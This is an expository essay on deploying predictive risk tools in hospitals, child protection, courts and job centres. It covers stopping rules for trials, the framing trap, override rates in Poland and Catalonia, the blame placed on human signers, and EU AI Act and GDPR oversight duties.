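By the time a model is in use, people have spent money on it and staked their reputations on it, so almost any result can look like a reason to give it another six months. A team should therefore write down its reasons for stopping before each test begins. If past data show that a simple rule would do as well, the project should already have stopped. For the later stages, the exact limits depend on the decision, but the rules could look like this:

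- *Silent run*: stop if scores often arrive after staff have acted, or if every useful threshold produces more alerts than they can answer.
- *Pilot*: stop if the work the model creates leaves staff too little time for other patients or families.
- *Trial*: stop if the results rule out the smallest benefit worth paying for, or if harm passes an agreed limit.
- *After launch*: switch the model off at once if its inputs are broken. Retire it if few people use it after a serious attempt to fix the cause, or if a cheaper method now does as well.

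Under the rule for trials, the team must choose the smallest worthwhile benefit beforehand. Suppose a hospital decides that the model must prevent at least 2 deaths per 100 patients with sepsis. If the trial estimates that it prevents 0.5, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.5, the hospital has a reason to stop, because even the most favourable value is too small. If the interval is instead −2 to 3, the result is not a reason to stop, because the trial was too small to tell whether the model meets the threshold. TRICORDER's result gave a reason to stop, since even the top of its interval was far below the rise the team had planned for.

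Testing the results repeatedly during a trial can also produce false positives. If a model has no effect and the team tests for a significant difference five times, the chance of finding one at least once is about 14%, instead of 5%. Trial statisticians therefore set a stricter significance threshold for early tests. The team should also give the power to stop the trial to someone who did not build or buy the model, and decide beforehand what staff will do on the day the model is switched off.

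## Why interaction design is neglected, and who should be responsible for it

Almost none of the AI devices authorised in the United States have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, so hospitals usually have to rely on tests of the model by itself. Researchers, developers and buyers all have reasons not to test further, and requiring a person to make the final decision can make further testing seem unnecessary.

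### How few models reach users

Lee and colleagues screened 3,393 articles published between 2010 and mid-2019 and found 44 (1.3%) that described a predictive model in clinical use. The search also returned many articles about other things, such as dosing guides and software for ordering drugs, so this percentage isn't the share of models that reach patients. But 44 is a small number for a decade in which researchers published a great many models.

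Of the 44 studies, 22 reported better clinical outcomes, 10 reported no improvement, and 12 did not evaluate clinical outcomes, often because they measured only how well the model predicted. Most of the studies were observational, so some of the reported improvements might have happened anyway.

The models in use were also mostly simple. Of the 30 that hospitals had built or adapted themselves, only three used machine learning or deep learning, while 17 used regression, a much older statistical method. The articles on the other ten didn't specify a method. So, at least by 2019, the accuracy gains that researchers were reporting from more complex models had little influence on which models hospitals used.

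### Why researchers and developers stop at accuracy

A researcher with a shared dataset can compare a new model with earlier ones in an afternoon. Grimon and Mills needed 16 months of maltreatment reports for their trial in Colorado, and a county willing to randomize which families' scores its workers saw. A researcher who needs several publications to get a job will find comparing models more attractive than running such a trial.

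In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), Lai, Chen and colleagues surveyed studies in which people made decisions with an AI's help. They collected over 130 papers and kept just over 80. They did not search two of the largest AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, partly because so few papers there involve human subjects.

Even studies with human subjects often take their task from whatever data are public. In several that Lai and colleagues list, participants guess whether a stranger earns more than $50,000 a year. Hardly anyone makes that judgment at work, but a popular dataset contains the answers. Predicting rearrest became the most common legal task after journalists published data on defendants in Florida. Such studies are cheap, and online workers can do the tasks, which may be why so few studies of reliance use professionals. This evidence shows what researchers publish,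 and the explanation based on careers and cost is an inference.

Development teams have a similar habit, which Buçinca and colleagues call the "ML-first" (machine-learning-first) approach. A team trains a model on data it already has, because that is convenient, and then gives the output to whoever makes the decision. For example, a county records which children a court removed from home, so a team predicts removal. A hotline worker might be more interested in whether a man the caller mentioned still lives with the family, but the database doesn't include that. Buçinca and colleagues would start by studying what the worker needs, even though this may mean collecting new data, such as labels for the intermediate steps of a decision.

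Their paper doesn't measure how often teams work this way. Reinmund and colleagues offer some support from fieldwork, but they place less of the blame on designers. A designer who understands the nurses perfectly may be unable to change a prediction target that managers have already set. Other problems arise after the design is finished. One hospital was introducing a model to warn of deteriorating patients when its laboratory changed the sensitivity of its troponin test, which detects heart damage. The test results then no longer meant what they had in the model's training data. At another site, doctors rarely saw the medical histories that a tool generated, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them.

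### The framing trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) traces the neglect to how computer scientists define a problem. Students learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything outside it. The *framing trap* means failing to model the whole system over which a goal such as fairness is supposed to hold.

The paper describes three places to draw the boundary, here applied to bail:

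| Frame | What it contains | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The model, judged on how well it links the given data to the given outcomes | Whether it predicts missed court dates on new cases |
| Data | The choice of data and outcomes as well | Whether arrest records are biased against one group |
| Sociotechnical | The judge and the court as well | Whom the court detains, and whether that is fair |

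Most work on fair machine learning uses the data frame. A developer working in this frame can guarantee, for instance, that detention rates for two groups will differ by no more than 5 percentage points. But the developer's calculation, though correct, leaves out the judge, who can break the guarantee by overriding the tool more often for one group.

Selbst and colleagues suggest that developers fall into this trap partly because their profession values portability, meaning code that works in many settings. A tool that takes account of how one county's judges behave is harder to reuse in the next county, and presumably harder to sell there.

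The review by Lee and colleagues has some evidence that models work less well when they aren't tailored to the site. Among studies that measured clinical outcomes, 16 of the 19 with a model built or adapted for the site reported an improvement, compared with 6 of the 13 with an off-the-shelf model. If the type of model made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Hospitals that built their own model may also have been better staffed or more eager to publish a success, which could explain some of the gap. Still, Epic's sepsis model also performed better after hospitals retrained it on their own records.

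### The case for accuracy first

There are good reasons to work on accuracy first. Screen design cannot make up for a model that ranks patients no better than chance. A team can compare ten models on old records in a week, whereas a trial of each would take years. Dividing the work is also efficient, because a good statistician may be a poor interviewer. Selbst and colleagues themselves call abstraction essential to computer science and describe most individual papers in the field as excellent on their own terms.

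But to divide the work, people have to agree on what each side will hand over. For a risk model, that includes the outcome to predict, the cases to cover and when the prediction must be ready, all of which depend on the workflow. Epic's sepsis model, for instance, looked much more accurate when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted than when only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis were. A team that chose between models by whole-stay accuracy could pick one that was good at recognising sepsis that doctors were already treating.

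Some of the work with users has to come before the work on accuracy. It need not be slow or expensive. Reinmund and colleagues did their fieldwork, including 53 interviews, in about six months, and much of it overlapped with the project they were studying. After this early work, a team can focus on accuracy alone and return to the staff when it has a model worth testing. The argument for putting accuracy first is strongest when everyone agrees on what the model should predict, such as whether an X-ray shows a broken bone. It is much weaker in child protection, where deciding what to predict is a large part of the problem.

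### When a person's signature replaces a test

After Toronto's beach tool failed, officials said that a person always made the final decision, but they did not answer questions about how often that person had overruled the tool, according to *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*. Epic responded similarly to criticism of its sepsis model, by pointing to the clinical workflows around its tools. The post calls this a bait and switch because vendors sell a tool on the promise of full automation, then cite the fine print about human judgment when something goes wrong.

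A tool can't easily save staff much time if they also have to check its output thoroughly. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases a year at half an hour each, or 5,000 hours in total, and buys a tool that reduces each case to a three-minute review. It saves 4,500 hours, but only if the reviewers don't redo the work. Three minutes is enough time to spot an impossible date of birth but not to reassess a family. The agency has to choose between most of the savings and a thorough check, and it should tell the public which one it chose.

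In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on such oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume abilities people mostly lack, such as judging how accurate an algorithm is and noticing when it is wrong. His evidence includes his own experiments with Chen.

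When people can't provide the oversight a policy requires, the policy still gives agencies a reason to adopt tools they would otherwise have found hard to defend. If a tool then causes harm, the vendor and the agency can both blame the person who was supposed to prevent it. Green concludes that oversight requirements can legitimise flawed tools without fixing them.

He proposes that institutions carry the burden instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool.

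An agency that claims its staff will catch a tool's errors could test this fairly cheaply by giving them past cases that include recommendations known to be wrong. Suppose the tool makes wrong recommendations in 500 of 5,000 cases a year. If staff catch 20% of the errors and overrule none of the correct recommendations, about 400 wrong decisions a year will remain, and the agency will have to justify using the tool despite them.

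Green may overstate how badly people oversee algorithms. Allegheny's hotline workers often coped with faulty scores, the Colorado teams seem to have made better decisions with a score, and a few of the judges in Angelova's study beat the algorithm. These results are evidence against any general claim that people cannot do it. But they also strengthen the case for testing, since nobody could have predicted from the policy alone which staff would succeed.

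The proposal could also protect bad practice. An agency can keep a poor method without justifying it but must go through a study and a public review to replace it, so a small county might give up on a useful tool. One remedy would be to require the same evidence about current decisions, which any fair comparison needs anyway, and to let agencies run limited pilots before full approval. Public review can also fail, because it is another human check. A committee that receives a 300-page assessment the night before a vote may approve it without scrutiny, just as a clerk may accept a score without questioning it.

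Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the debate focuses too much on one person using one machine. She argues that professionals develop the expertise they need for oversight by working with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. A caseworker who used to ask a colleague about a puzzling family may stop doing so once the screen shows a precise number. The essay is theoretical and presents no new data, but its argument is consistent with the Colorado trial, in which teams discussed each case together. The argument adds to Green's proposal more than it contradicts it, because someone still has to give staff the time to talk.

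### What override rates can show

Governments that defend a tool by saying an official is in charge seldom publish how often that official disagrees with it. Poland is an exception. In 2014 its job centres began using 24 pieces of information to sort each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. The third profile was for people with the most serious difficulties, who were offered little in practice. Clerks could change the computer's choice, but early statistics showed they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

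HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. If a clerk and a computer each assigned profiles at random in those proportions, they would agree 53% of the time. A clerk who knew the person would agree with a sensible system more often than that. But two independent judgments of how employable someone is would be unlikely to match in 99% of cases, so most clerks were probably not making their own.

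AlgorithmWatch says that clerks mostly lacked time to consider the result and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG adds that the rules made a person's category hard to change. Trust in the system doesn't seem to have been the reason, since in the government's own evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

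The official rate may also miss some disagreement. Clerks had to fit a person's account of their main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 set answers. A clerk who disliked the likely result could choose a different answer, and the statistics would count the clerk as agreeing with the new profile. AlgorithmWatch reports that local offices used the system in very different ways, and that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to match what the unemployed person expected.

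The Polish figure is good evidence that the formal check seldom changed anything, but it doesn't show how many profiles were wrong. That requires other evidence, such as the state audit office's finding that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination.

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Professionals make the final decision on parole and can disagree with the tool. But their evaluation seems to match it in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, concludes that people seem to accept the result by default.

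The agreement rate is not enough to support that conclusion. If most inmates are clearly low-risk, the tool and the professionals will agree about most of them without either influencing the other. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, describes it in ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza* as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If experts are stricter when they judge alone, near-total agreement in practice might mean that the tool has made them more lenient. Whether that is good depends on whether the tool's assessments or the experts' own were correct in the cases where they would have differed.

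It would help to know whether professionals disagree with the tool where it is weak. Euronews (2024) describes an audit by a Spanish firm, Dribia, that found no serious discrimination by age, gender or nationality in data from 2015 to 2020. But the tool failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. If professionals accepted 95% of scores overall but only 60% for these inmates, their oversight would be useful, whereas a 95% rate for both would mean they were missing a known fault.

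An agreement rate also needs a baseline. In Dane County, the judge's decisions usually matched the recommendation even when the judge couldn't see it, so the tool did not cause most of the agreement. Neither Poland nor Catalonia seems to have published such a comparison.

### Who gets the blame

When a decision turns out badly, the person who signed it is the easiest to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. That person may have had little control over what happened.

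One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and much of the blame went to the operators, who didn't realise it was open. But the light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether it had closed. An investigation that looked only for operator error would have left this design flaw in place.

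When a caseworker relies on a faulty score or a doctor's AI misses a tumour, whether the operator deserves the blame depends on whether they had the information, time and authority to act differently. If they did, blaming them may be fair. For example, a radiologist who signs reports without opening the images can't blame the software for what they missed.

How people assign blame can depend on the workflow. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors judged whether a radiologist who had used AI had breached the duty of care. About 75% found a breach when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the difference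 is unlikely to be due to chance. But mock jurors don't hear days of expert testimony, and a verdict depends on more than whether there was a breach.

The result gives doctors a reason to prefer reading twice, whether or not it helps patients. In the heart-sound trial, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate than people who saw it first. A hospital could therefore pay for a second reading mainly as protection in court, and that protection is limited, since over half the jurors blamed the radiologist even with two readings. The money might still be well spent, but the hospital should record it as a legal cost and not assume it makes patients safer.

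### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design *high-risk* systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include tools for assessing the risk of reoffending and for deciding who gets public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

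These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a later law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The change took effect in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of RisCanvi and of VioGén, a Spanish police tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, argues that Article 14's oversight duty is ineffective in practice. The study draws on laws, technical assessments and official documents, and its claim can't rest on observation of the article in force. The concern is still reasonable, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to notice over-reliance but sets no error rate that they must achieve. A vendor could add a training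 video and an "override" button, and an agency could present those as oversight. Whether the duty works will depend largely on whether regulators ask for results from real users.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but in most of these cases people can still ask for a human to step in. Green points out that the word "solely" lets an agency escape the rule by having someone click "accept".

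The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

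After this ruling, an override rate may matter legally as well as scientifically. An office whose clerks accept 99% of profiles would find it harder to argue that the clerks decide. But the court didn't define "strongly", so a tool that officials follow in 80% of cases could fall on either side. Officials can also agree with a tool often without deferring to it, as in Catalonia. An organisation would have a much better defence if it could show what its staff decide without the score, rather than only that they signed the decision.

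Poland's government abolished its profiling system after the constitutional court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the system could use. The ruling rested on this formal point, not on the clerks' failure to check the profiles, even though that failure may have mattered more to the people profiled.

The US states of Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building frameworks for AI in government, which between them include inventories of systems, impact assessments, central governance bodies and duties of human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, welcomes these frameworks but warns that lawmakers may assume a person who is present is also exercising judgment. In his research, people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious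 errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long use, and whether they have a realistic chance to override the tool under time pressure. An impact assessment could include both tests, but an assessment completed before launch cannot show the effect of months of use.

### Dividing the duties

A sensible rule is to give each duty to whoever has the information and the power to carry it out. That spreads responsibility over at least four parties:

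| | Duties | Evidence they should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | State which decision the model is for and when its prediction is ready; test it with the kind of people who will use it; make broken inputs visible | Accuracy at the moment of decision, and results with real users |
| Buying institution | Compare the tool with current practice and a cheaper alternative; test the planned oversight; keep the power to switch the tool off | A local test, and a public reason for adopting the tool |
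| Manager | Give staff enough time and a named role; protect people who override for good reasons; review accepted scores as well as overrides | Time per case, and a log of reported faults and what happened to them |
| User | Consider what the score leaves out; record reasons for departing from it; report scores that look wrong | Notes on individual cases |

In the case of Allegheny's software fault, the developer should have made the system flag any family whose records suddenly went blank. The county should have compared the live scores each week with what it expected. A manager who heard that a score looked odd should have reported it that day. A worker who saw a score that didn't fit a family's long case file should have reported it too.

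Some duties can't be passed to people lower in the table. A user can't fix a badly chosen target, and a manager can't give staff time that the institution hasn't paid for. In Poland, a clerk who accepted a wrong profile because people were waiting and her supervisor disliked changes was responsible for very little of the result. The job centre and the ministry had set her working conditions. She would have been more responsible if she'd had twenty minutes, a clear right to change the profile and good reason to think it wrong.

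Duties can still move up if the contract allows it. A buyer can insist on access to the scores and logs, permission to publish an independent evaluation, and notice before the developer changes the model. A hospital can't reasonably promise that its nurses will catch a model's errors if it can't inspect those errors itself. Developers often cite trade secrets to refuse outside scrutiny, as *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* notes, so a buyer should settle these terms before signing.

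The people being scored also need a way to take part in this arrangement, because they are often the first to know that a record about them is wrong. The law that introduced Poland's profiling of unemployed people gave them no right to learn how the system had classified them or to demand that a person reconsider. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the questions and scoring rules only after disputes with the ministry, one of which went to court. An institution could instead show people the facts behind their score and name someone with the authority to correct errors. It would have to pay for that person's time and include the cost when calculating what the tool saves.
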